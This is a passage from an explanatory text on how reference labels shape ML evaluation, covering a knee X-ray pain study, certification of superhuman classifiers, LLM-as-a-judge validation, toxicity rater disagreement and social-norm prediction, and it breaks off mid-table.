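Patients' records confirm the predictions of sex and race, though nobody can fully explain them. For knee pain, it is also unclear whether the label is the right one.

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joints, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its creators developed the scale in the 1950s on white British patients. In the US, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Their extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress or isolation, or the grade might miss damage visible in the X-ray.

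Pierson and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations by changing the label. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* singles out their study because they built an algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity. They trained a network mainly to predict patients' reported pain instead of the radiologists' grade, using X-rays of 2,877 patients, and tested it on another 1,295. The pain score comes from a questionnaire and runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower than the others, nearly all of whom were white.

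The researchers then fitted a regression of the form

pain score = a + b × severity + c × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0)

where c is the gap that remains between Black patients and others whose knees are equally bad according to the chosen measure of severity.

| Measure of severity | Remaining gap in points | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
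| Network's predicted pain | 6.1 | 43% |

The network's prediction accounted for 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. For the gaps by income and education, the ratios were 2.0 and 3.6.

The network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did, but the grade describes the joint's structure, and the radiologists had not been asked to estimate pain. The network did not predict pain very well either, explaining 16% of the variation, against 10% for the grade.

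Doctors can ask patients how much their knees hurt, so predicting pain from an image is interesting for what it might reveal about where the pain comes from. US National Academies slides on the study include the bold inference that if the knee image predicts pain, the pain is "in the knee" and not in the head.

The work on race reveals a flaw in this inference. If networks can predict race from chest and hand X-rays, they may also be able to predict it from knee X-rays. A network could then predict worse pain for Black patients only because Black patients in the training data reported more of it. Adjusting for that prediction would shrink the racial gap in pain even if the network had learned nothing about joint damage.

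Pierson and colleagues anticipated this and found that the prediction still tracked pain after they adjusted for race, income and education. Within each group, it also tracked pain better than the grade did. The network had therefore learned more than race. But it could have learned about both race and joints, in which case the 43% would be too high.

Pierson and colleagues also retrained the network without any Black patients, so that it could not learn that they report more pain. Its predictions still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers credit the difference to diverse training data, from which a network can learn about kinds of damage that are rarer in white patients. The difference would also arise if those networks had learned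 to recognise race. There is therefore good evidence that the X-ray shows something the grade misses, but a fifth is a safer estimate than 43% of how much of the gap it accounts for.

Reports of pain also reflect mood, sleep, painkillers and what each person calls "severe". An X-ray may show some of these influences indirectly, through body weight or the effects of a physical job. Long-term pain can also change how somebody uses a leg, so a feature of the image could be a result of the pain rather than its cause. The prediction remained strongly associated with pain after the researchers adjusted for weight, age, past injuries, smoking and several other factors. They could not determine which features of the knee it relied on.

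The researchers have evidence that the prediction reflects more than a patient's mood on the day. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose predicted pain was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. Lasting stress could produce the same pattern, though, if it left some trace in the image.

The choice of label matters for treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that made knees with both severe pain and severe damage eligible for surgery. When they measured damage by the network's prediction instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that were eligible rose from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative, since they could not observe how surgeons decide or how the patients would fare.

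A doctor deciding whether to operate needs to know if a new knee would relieve the patient's pain, which neither the grade nor the pain score measures. A patient may be right about how much her knee hurts and still get no relief from the operation. To find out whether the network selects the right patients for surgery, researchers would have to follow people with high predicted pain and low grades, some who had the operation and some who did not, and ask them a year later how their knees felt.

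## Certifying a model as better than its annotators

Patients can say how much their knees hurt, so researchers studying knee pain did not have to treat a radiologist's opinion as the correct answer. For many tasks, though, the only labels are the opinions of hired annotators. The usual scoring counts a program as wrong whenever it disagrees with them, even if the annotators made the mistake. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, asked whether the annotators' own labels can show that a program is more accurate than they are.

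The method compares an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy with a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is above the annotator's upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the oracle labels, which nobody has seen.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

A program trained on people's labels can become more accurate than they are, although researchers have often treated the rate at which annotators agree with each other as a limit on how well any program can do. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested that limit with two simulated annotators. Both tended to give the likelier label for each item but sometimes gave the other one. Their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was only 0.16. A program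 trained on 1,000 of their labels agreed with them at about 0.35, because it gave the likelier label every time.

The program could still beat the annotators' agreement when the annotators had different thresholds for saying "yes". It did worse when it lacked information that they were using. In all these simulations, though, much of the annotators' error was random, and training averages out random error. If most annotators make the same mistake on the same kind of item, a program trained on their labels will learn that mistake.

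### A ceiling for people and a floor for the program

Let aᵢ be the accuracy of annotator i, and A the average over all annotators. Xu and colleagues assume that annotators tend to be right about the same items: if one has labelled an item correctly, any other is at least as likely as usual to have done so too. This is plausible, since some items are easy for everybody. The chance that annotators i and j are both right is then at least aᵢ × aⱼ. Two annotators who are both right also agree, so

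agreement between i and j ≥ aᵢ × aⱼ

Averaging over all pairs, including each annotator paired with themselves, turns the right-hand side into A². Taking the square root gives the ceiling:

A ≤ √(mean pairwise agreement)

If the mean agreement is 81%, for example, the average annotator is at most 90% accurate.

Annotators always agree with themselves, so including self-pairs raises the ceiling, especially for small panels. Xu and colleagues therefore also report a lower, approximate ceiling that excludes self-pairs. The annotators' average accuracy can exceed this approximate ceiling when they differ in skill. Suppose one of two annotators is always right and the other is right half the time on yes/no questions. Their average accuracy is 75%, but they agree on only half the items, so the approximate ceiling is √0.5, or about 71%.

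The floor requires a different assumption. Xu and colleagues combine the annotators' labels, usually by majority vote. They assume that when the majority is wrong, the program is at least as likely to give the right label as any particular wrong one, including the majority's. Where the majority is right, agreeing with it is the same as being right. Where it is wrong, the program agrees with it no more often than it gives the right answer. Over all items, therefore,

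agreement with the majority ≤ accuracy of the program

The program's true accuracy is thus at least as high as its ordinary benchmark score. In the published version of the paper, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) call the second assumption "rather mild" because even random guessing satisfies it. But the assumption concerns exactly the items the annotators got wrong, and a trained program, unlike a random guesser, may have learned their mistakes.

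### Colours, shapes and sentences

To check the theory, Xu and colleagues generated images whose correct labels they knew. Each contained 20 to 40 coloured shapes, and ten annotators had to name the most common colour in 100 images and the most common shape in another 100. This can be hard to judge by eye when the counts are close, as in one image with 15 blue objects, 14 red and 11 yellow. The annotators' average accuracy was 83.6% for colour and 54.2% for shape.

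The researchers compared them with two programs that detected and counted the objects, a stronger one trained on 512 images and a weaker one trained on 128. Both bounds held. The lower bound on the stronger program's accuracy exceeded the upper bound on human accuracy once the panel had more than four annotators for colour and more than six for shape. The assumption about the majority's mistakes also held. When the majority named the wrong colour, both programs were right every time. When it named the wrong shape, the stronger program was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%.

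This experiment was an easy test of that assumption. The detectors apparently learned from the computer's record of what it had drawn, so they could not pick up people's errors.

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to published results on two collections of sentences. In SNLI, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST, they rate the sentiment of sentences, and researchers use the ratings to sort the sentences into two or five categories. The programs behind these results date from around 2020 and are now of historical interest.

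| Task | Strict human ceiling | Approximate human ceiling | Best program's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, three labels | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.919 |
| SST, two labels | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| SST, five labels | 0.790 | 0.660 | 0.591 |

The method certified the best programs on SNLI and two-label SST as superhuman, but none on five-label SST. The choice of labels mattered, as it did for the Martian terrain classifier. BERT-large scored 0.949 with two labels, above the approximate ceiling, and 0.555 with five, well below it. The two-label version also leaves out neutral sentences, which are presumably among the harder ones to label.

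Since each test set is only a sample, Xu and colleagues also calculated the confidence that a program is better than its annotators, provided the assumptions hold. Their best figures, both based on the approximate ceiling, were 99.99% for the SNLI program and 62% for the two-label SST program. With the strict ceiling, the same formula gives about 71% for SNLI and no assurance for SST. So even if the assumptions hold, the SNLI result is less secure than it looks, and the SST result is weak.

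### A stereotype that passes the test

Suppose a large panel of annotators looks at photographs of hospital staff and labels each person "doctor" or "nurse". The hospital's payroll records the correct answers, but the annotators cannot see it. For 70% of the photographs, 90% of annotators are right. The other 30% show people who don't fit the annotators' stereotype of their job, such as male nurses, and only 35% of annotators label them correctly. The average annotator's accuracy is

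0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.735

Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong. If they make their choices independently for each photograph, their mean agreement is

0.70 × (0.90² + 0.10²) + 0.30 × (0.35² + 0.65²) ≈ 0.74

and its square root gives a human ceiling of about 0.86.

A program that always gives the majority's label agrees with the majority on every photograph, so its supposed accuracy floor is 1.0 and the method certifies it as superhuman. Its actual accuracy is 0.70, lower than the average annotator's, because the majority is wrong about all the people who don't fit the stereotype.

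The ceiling is sound here because annotators do tend to be right about the same photographs, but the assumption behind the floor fails. It requires that when the majority is wrong about a male nurse, the program is at least as likely to label him "nurse" as "doctor". In these cases the program never labels him "nurse".

A program that copies the majority on only 90% of photographs of each kind also passes, with an accuracy of 66%. Any program that passes in this example violates the assumption, because it can only get above 0.86 by agreeing with the majority on more than half of the photographs that the majority gets wrong. A larger test set would not reveal the problem. With 10,000 photographs, the confidence score would be almost 100%, because the score accounts for sampling error but not for a false assumption.

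Xu and colleagues warn that the method can fail if annotators collude, but a shared stereotype has the same effect. They also recommend collecting some oracle labels to check the assumptions, which would work well here. Looking up 100 people on the payroll would reveal about 30 whom the majority had mislabelled, and the copying program would be wrong about all of them.

### One right answer per item

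The payroll can expose the stereotype because each person has one correct job title. Xu and colleagues' theorems assume that every item has one correct label, even if nobody knows it. If an item has no single correct label, as with the restaurant review that praises the food and condemns the service, a program's "oracle accuracy" is undefined. The formulas still produce upper and lower bounds, because they only need rates of agreement.

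When a category is contested, the certificate's validity can depend on whose definition is correct. Suppose 60% of annotators use one definition and 40% another, and the two give different labels for 30% of items. The human ceiling is about 0.93. A program that perfectly applies the majority's definition always agrees with the majority, so it passes. If the majority's definition is correct, the program is 100% accurate and the average annotator 88%. If the minority's is correct, the program is 70% accurate and the average annotator 82%. The rates of agreement are the same in both cases, so someone has to choose a definition before anyone can check the assumption behind the floor.

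Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate some sources of disagreement. They write the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t as

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ the error caused by the item itself, ρᵢ the annotator's lasting tendencies and σᵢⱼₜ passing influences such as tiredness. One of their examples of a difficult item is "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which doesn't make clear whether the bird or the cage can talk. Asking more people, or asking the same people again, helps to isolate the last two terms. But μⱼ and βⱼ always appear together, so a mistake that an item provokes in nearly everybody looks just like the truth. Only outside information can separate them.

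Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks where the true label differs between annotators, and they propose a diagnostic for whether one shared truth or a separate truth for each annotator fits the data better. They applied the framework to natural language inference, the same kind of task as SNLI, and found that items, annotators and circumstances all affected the labels. A developer could run such a diagnostic before asking whether a program is superhuman.

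Annotators can also say that an item has more than one acceptable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for testing "judges", language models that grade the output of other models. If raters must choose "yes" or "no", a firm "yes" looks the same as an arbitrary choice between two reasonable answers. In a test with five commercial models, the judge that looked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen after allowing for several reasonable ratings. That study was about toxicity, on which raters may also disagree on principle.

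### Doing without an answer key

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to test a more modest claim, that a program can stand in for an annotator. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the program or the omitted annotator is closer to the remaining annotators' labels. The program passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators, with an allowance for being cheaper. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. On nine of ten datasets, at least one language model passed.

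The program that copies the doctor-and-nurse stereotype would pass easily. It is at least as close to the rest of the panel as the missing annotator on every photograph, whereas the missing annotator is at least as close as the program on only 82.5%. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the procedure to datasets in which different people label different items. It replaces one human label per item with the program's and checks that agreement within the panel does not fall by more than a small margin. Copying the stereotype would raise agreement, so the program would pass this test too. Both tests can justify using a program to predict a panel's opinion, but passing does not mean that the program is more accurate than the panel's members.

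Another approach estimates accuracy by comparing several classifiers with each other. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the idea that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree. Their method also uses logical constraints. If an item cannot belong to two categories at once, and one classifier puts it in the first while another puts it in the second, at least one of them is wrong. On four datasets, the estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy.

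Agreement is much weaker evidence when programs share mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten language models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation among nine models was 0.39, and they were worth only 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test.

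Shared errors also distort the scores of the models being judged. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrate models less accurate than themselves because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. They underrate more accurate models because they sometimes reject those models' correct answers, so a judge is least suited to identifying a model more accurate than itself.

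Some errors can be detected without labels. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri et al., 2023) reports that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 predicted sports records that got better and then worse, which a record can't do. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out which accuracies are logically possible given several judges' answers. For example, if two judges disagree on 40% of yes/no questions, they cannot both be more than 80% accurate, because one of them is wrong each time they disagree. This holds even when the judges' errors are correlated. But judges who always agree could all be right or all be wrong, and a program that applies a stereotype consistently will pass a consistency check.

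If researchers know how often human checkers make mistakes, they can correct for them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula

θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

where θ is the program's true accuracy, r the share of its answers that checkers mark as correct, s the share of right answers they mark as correct, and α the share of wrong answers they mark as correct. If the hospital annotators check the copying program, they accept 90% of its right answers, 65% of its wrong ones and 82.5% overall. The formula correctly gives 70%.

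But s and α depend on which mistakes the program makes. If researchers had measured them using another program, whose errors were spread evenly over the photographs, they would have found that checkers accept 73.5% of right answers and 26.5% of wrong ones. With those values, the formula puts the copying program's accuracy at 119%. Researchers therefore need some trusted labels for the program they are testing. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend a small set of trusted examples for finding the mistakes that judges share. If no single expert can supply the right answer, specialists may still be able to rule out wrong ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) develops this approach.

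*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a similar correction for the errors of AI judges. It treats human evaluation as the truth and assumes that people either don't disagree or have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements. For a contested category, this assumes away the problem of deciding which label is correct.

### "Superhuman" on language benchmarks

Most claims that language models outperform people rest on a simpler comparison of a model's benchmark score with the average human score, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how researchers had obtained the human scores for SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks. At least one of the five leading programs beat people on six of the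 ten.

On almost all the tasks, people and programs answered different sets of questions. The programs were scored on the full test, but the people often answered only 100 questions, which in one case was 3% of it. Some human scores came from a majority vote and another was an average of individuals' scores, so "human performance" did not mean the same thing on every task. Some annotators earned as little as $3.60 an hour. On one task with only two possible answers, the human score was just 81.8%. The benchmark's creators had not reported what the annotators earned, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay may explain the poor result.

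The answer keys also contained mistakes. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the correct answer in the key is "true" when the question is whether washing your hair with it is bad. On another question, about what affects the motion of an object, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked wrong. Careful readers lose points on such questions, while a program can gain them if it has learned the habits of the people who wrote the key.

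In several datasets of sentence pairs like SNLI, programs that saw only the second sentence did better than always guessing the most common label, even though the task is to compare the two sentences. Crowdworkers asked to write a contradiction had often just added a negation, so programs could guess the label from a word like "not". A program can therefore agree closely with annotators without doing the task they were given.

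Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, but that nobody could claim the opposite either. Models have improved enormously since then, but the old human scores are no more reliable. Newer benchmarks often omit the details needed to judge how models compare with people. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people taking the test.

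Models may also have trained on the benchmark questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that the full question sets and answers of popular benchmarks have been online for years. If a model has trained on them, its score is not comparable with that of a person seeing the exam for the first time.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes making the human baseline more uniform by testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. This would show which people a "superhuman" model had beaten, but it would not correct mistakes in the answer key.

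## Toxic comments on which raters disagree

The reference labels for a toxicity classifier can be doubtful even if nobody made a mistake in compiling them. "Toxic" is a catch-all for insults, threats and other comments that people don't want to see online, and people disagree about which comments those are. Developers usually pay several people to rate each comment and use the majority's answer as the label.

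Suppose three of five raters call a comment toxic and two do not. The reference label is "toxic", so three raters are right, two are wrong, and their average accuracy is 60%. A program that answers "toxic" scores 100%. Now take 100 comments. The raters are unanimous on 60 of them, split 4–1 on 20 and split 3–2 on the other 20. The average rater's accuracy is

0.60 × 100% + 0.20 × 80% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%

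A program that always predicts the majority label scores 100%, and one that gets it wrong on ten of the 100 comments scores 90%, still two points above the average rater. A program can reach either score without any information about toxicity that the raters lack. If the score instead measures how often a program's answer matches an individual rater's, the perfect majority predictor gets 88%. No program that gives one answer per comment can do better, because any other answer would match fewer raters.

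### Separating slips from opinions

Some disagreement is noise, since people misread comments, click the wrong button or change their minds. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) devised a way to remove this noise and keep the remaining disagreement. They try to estimate each rater's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if they could rate the same comment repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers.

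The method relies on comments that the same person rated twice. Let f be the chance that a rating differs from the rater's primary label. When there are two possible answers, people contradict themselves if exactly one of their two ratings is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is

r = 2f(1 − f)

which gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

People are less consistent about borderline comments, so the researchers calculate f separately for each level of disagreement. Their toxicity data came from Jigsaw, a Google unit that had collected ratings of 1.8 million comments. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is about 0.176.

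If a share s of people have "toxic" as their primary label, the share who actually answer "toxic" is (1 − f)s + f(1 − s). Solving for s gives

s = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

For the comment that three of five raters called toxic, this is (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. Removing the noise makes the majority slightly larger, but about a third of people still hold the opposite view. The researchers then draw ten labels for each comment in these proportions and score a program against all ten.

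They first tried this on an imaginary program that always predicts the majority label. It would get a perfect score on an ordinary test, but against individual primary labels it scored as follows:

| Task | Score against individuals |
|---|---|
| Rating comments as toxic | AUC of 0.73 |
| Rating the credibility of news articles | 62.6% accuracy |
| Rating web pages for adult content | 79.5% accuracy |
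| Recognising objects in small photographs | 91.1% accuracy |
| Choosing which sense of a word a sentence uses | 99.7% accuracy |

An actual toxicity classifier fell from an AUC of 0.973 to 0.726. (The abstract's figures, "from .95 to .73", compare the ordinary score of a real classifier with the adjusted score of the imaginary one.)

The imaginary program also found only 49% of individual "toxic" judgements, so when somebody firmly considered a comment toxic, the majority label was "not toxic" slightly more than half the time. A moderator who relied on the majority label would leave those comments up, and every one of those decisions would count as correct under the usual accuracy measure.

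The exact size of the drop is uncertain. When the researchers estimated noise from patterns across raters instead of from repeated ratings, the AUC for toxicity was 0.81, not 0.73. They had to use this method for news credibility, photographs and word senses, so the rows of the table are not strictly comparable. As a check, they took 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times and treated each person's most frequent answer as their primary label. The correction moved the AUC only about a third of the way to the score based on those answers. Still, no plausible amount of noise would make the result for toxicity similar to the result for word senses.

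### Who disagrees with whom

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) had a large and varied group of people rate comments, and found some form of disagreement on 85% of them. People's experience of harassment affected their ratings. Even when everyone agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult.

Ratings also vary with raters' politics and prejudices. In the two online studies reported in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), conservative raters and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. They were more likely to rate posts as toxic if they were written in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites several studies in which toxicity classifiers overestimated the toxicity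 of posts in this dialect. Biased ratings in the training data are a plausible cause.

Raters who disagree with the majority may also understand a comment better than the majority does. Suppose a comment contains a coded insult that 90% of the insulted group recognise but only 20% of other people do. If the group makes up a tenth of the raters, 27% of raters will call the comment toxic and the reference label will be "not toxic". The minority is right about what the comment means, but a program that learned to recognise the insult would be marked wrong.

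### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that whoever builds a classifier should say whose judgement it follows. Their system lets the builder choose the makeup of a jury, usually of twelve, from the kinds of people found among the raters, such as six women and six men. It predicts how each rater would score a new comment, fills the seats at random with raters who fit, and averages their predicted scores. It does this for 100 juries and returns the median of their averages.

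The allocation of jury seats can decide the verdict. On the researchers' 0-to-4 scale, a comment counts as toxic if the jurors' average score is at least 1. Suppose the predicted score for the coded insult is 1.5 for jurors from the insulted group and 0.7 for everyone else. If the group has four of the twelve seats, the average is 0.97 and the comment stays up. With five seats, the average is 1.03 and the comment counts as toxic. The system can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so a builder can see how much the result depends on the jury's makeup. It can also vary the jury by topic, for example by adding women when a comment is about women's rights.

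To train the system, Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 people. Two people who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether it was toxic at all. The table shows how far three classifiers' predictions were, on average, from an individual's rating:

| What the classifier knows about the rater | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
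| Demographic groups only | 0.81 |
| Groups and individual identity | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement came from knowing the individual rater. This is a reason not to treat "what women think" or "what conservatives think" as a single opinion, and it is why the system models people instead of groups. Accuracy still differed between groups, though. The classifier that knew nothing about the rater was off by 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.87 for white raters. The full system reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60.

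The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times the share of non-white people among the original raters, and they changed an average of 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. Changes were more common on divisive comments. But some of these decisions would probably have changed with any jury, because the ordinary classifier had a different design and was worse at predicting even the original raters' averages.

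The builder must still decide who should be on the jury. Gordon and colleagues accept that a builder who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a company could use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that users can object to it.

### ChatGPT against crowd workers

Language models have made it cheap to label text without human raters. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT label 6,183 tweets and news articles by features such as topic or stance. On average, it was about 25 percentage points more accurate than workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of what a worker's label cost.

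The reference labels came from trained annotators, and the researchers calculated accuracy only on texts where two of them had agreed. ChatGPT therefore matched the trained annotators' interpretation of the categories more closely than the crowd workers did. It could not have scored higher than the trained annotators, because their labels counted as correct.

Leaving out the texts on which raters disagreed also removes many of the hardest cases. In the earlier example of 100 comments, keeping only those on which two randomly chosen raters agree would remove, on average, 12 of the 20 comments with a 3–2 split and none of the unanimous ones. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can apply clear categories, but it reveals little about how the model handles disputed ones.

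Gilardi and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's labels agreed with each other more than the crowd workers' or the trained annotators' labels did. But two runs of one model are more like one person answering twice than two people answering independently. Haldar and Hockenmaier, however, found in *Rating Roulette* that language models gave the same text different scores on different runs, and in the worst cases the scores were almost arbitrary.

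The results of follow-up studies were mixed but mostly favoured the models. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes one in which GPT-3.5, given examples with explanations, beat crowd workers on one task and matched them on two. In another, ChatGPT did best on five tasks, and freely available models also beat the crowd workers. *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators? Sometimes* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, 2023) is more guarded.

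### When more than one rating is defensible

A single rater may also consider more than one answer reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "rating indeterminacy". It causes trouble when raters have to pick one answer.

Suppose ten people rate a comment. Three think only "toxic" is reasonable, three think only "not toxic" is, and four would accept either. If those four give the writer the benefit of the doubt, the comment gets three votes for "toxic". If they are cautious, it gets seven. The reference label changes even though nobody's opinion of the comment does. An AI judge could match these raters on which labels are reasonable and still score badly because it chooses differently when either label is acceptable.

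If the raters can instead tick every answer they find reasonable, seven will tick "toxic" and seven will tick "not toxic", whichever way they lean when forced to choose. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judge that looked best on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than the one they chose using the fuller answers.

The earlier version of their paper shows how much can depend on the missing information. It used Civil Comments, the collection behind Jigsaw's data, where the available ratings combine "not toxic" and "hard to say". These ratings don't show how many of the raters would also have accepted "toxic", so Guerdan and colleagues tried several possible shares. At 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 best matched people's decisions about which comments to remove. At 30% or more, Mistral Small matched them best, though it matched only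 6% of decisions when the share was zero.

Adding a "maybe" option and telling raters when to use it is a fix that requires fewer ratings. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per comment with that option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

### A replacement test, step by step

The alternative annotator test, with which Calderon and colleagues check whether a program can stand in for a person, works as follows for tasks with fixed categories:

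1. At least three people label a sample of items, and so does the program.
2. The tester leaves out one person. For each item, the tester calculates what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the program, and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
3. The program gets a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and the person gets a point if theirs is at least as high as the program's. Both get a point for a tie.
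4. The tester averages the points over all items and subtracts an allowance from the person's average, because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. The program beats that person if its average is higher than the reduced figure by more than chance would explain.
6. The tester repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The program passes if it beats at least half of them.

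The allowance is generous. A program that averages 0.80 against an expert's 0.95 can still win, because the expert's figure drops to 0.75.

Here is what happens with the comment that three of five raters called toxic:

| Rater left out | Labels from the other four | Rater's share | Program's share if it answers "toxic" | Program's share if it answers "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "toxic" | 2 toxic, 2 not toxic | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
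| Said "not toxic" | 3 toxic, 1 not toxic | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A program that answers "toxic" ties with three raters and beats two. This fits Calderon and colleagues' theorem that always predicting the majority gets the highest possible score. But a program that answers "not toxic" ties with all five. If every comment in the sample split 3–2, a program that always sided with the minority would never lose to a rater and so would pass the test, even though its accuracy against the majority labels would be zero.

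This result is sensible for a test of whether a program can replace a human annotator, because an annotator might well have given either answer on so close a vote. On a 4–1 split, the program would lose to the four if it sided with the one.

Whether models pass depends heavily on what they judge. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, experts assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, beat three of the four experts overall, but when the researchers tested the ten aspects separately, every model failed on four of them. Models passed in about half of the cases with *AltRA-Test*, the later variant for panels whose members label different items.

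### Careless and prejudiced ratings

Anyone who wants to keep every rater's view has to answer the objection that some ratings are careless or bigoted, and that a majority vote at least overrides the occasional bad one.

Repeated ratings help only against erratic carelessness. A worker who clicks "not toxic" on everything to finish sooner never contradicts himself, so the deconvolution treats his answers as firm opinions. To catch him, a developer needs to include a few comments whose label is not in dispute, such as an explicit death threat.

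Prejudice is harder to deal with because it is usually consistent. Someone who always rates African American English as toxic will pass any test of reliability. Some of these raters misunderstand the language and take a friendly phrase for a hostile one. A developer can test for this by asking raters what the phrase means, and has good reason to discard the ratings of those who don't know. Other raters understand the phrase and still object to it, so discarding their ratings means deciding whose standards should apply. A forum for Black users might rightly discard them, but its classifier's accuracy would then measure agreement with the raters it kept.

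The objection is therefore a good argument against weighting every rating equally, but a poor one for recording only the majority's answer. A majority vote among five raters cancels a prejudice held by one of them, but if three share it, it becomes the reference label. If the developer has kept the individual ratings and some information about who gave them, someone can still discover the shared prejudice and recalculate the labels.

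## Everyday social norms

Toxicity labels cause trouble because a developer has to reduce several opinions to one. With social norms, the average opinion may be what a researcher wants to know. Whether Americans accept eating on a bus depends on what Americans think, so a survey seems the right way to find out.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict the results of such a survey. The survey combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Each of the 555 US participants rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating that people from the United States would give each scenario.

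A model's error is the average distance between its estimates and the survey averages, and a participant's error is calculated in the same way from their own ratings.

| Model | Average error in points | Participants beaten | Participants beaten with estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

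The abstract gives the unrounded figure for GPT-4.5 and the rounded ones for the other three. The rounded figures are fairer, because people could answer only in whole numbers, but the choice makes little difference.

### Where the models went wrong

Some of the models' errors were large. The table shows how far each model's estimate was above or below the survey average:

| Scenario | Survey average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
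|---|---|---|---|---|---|
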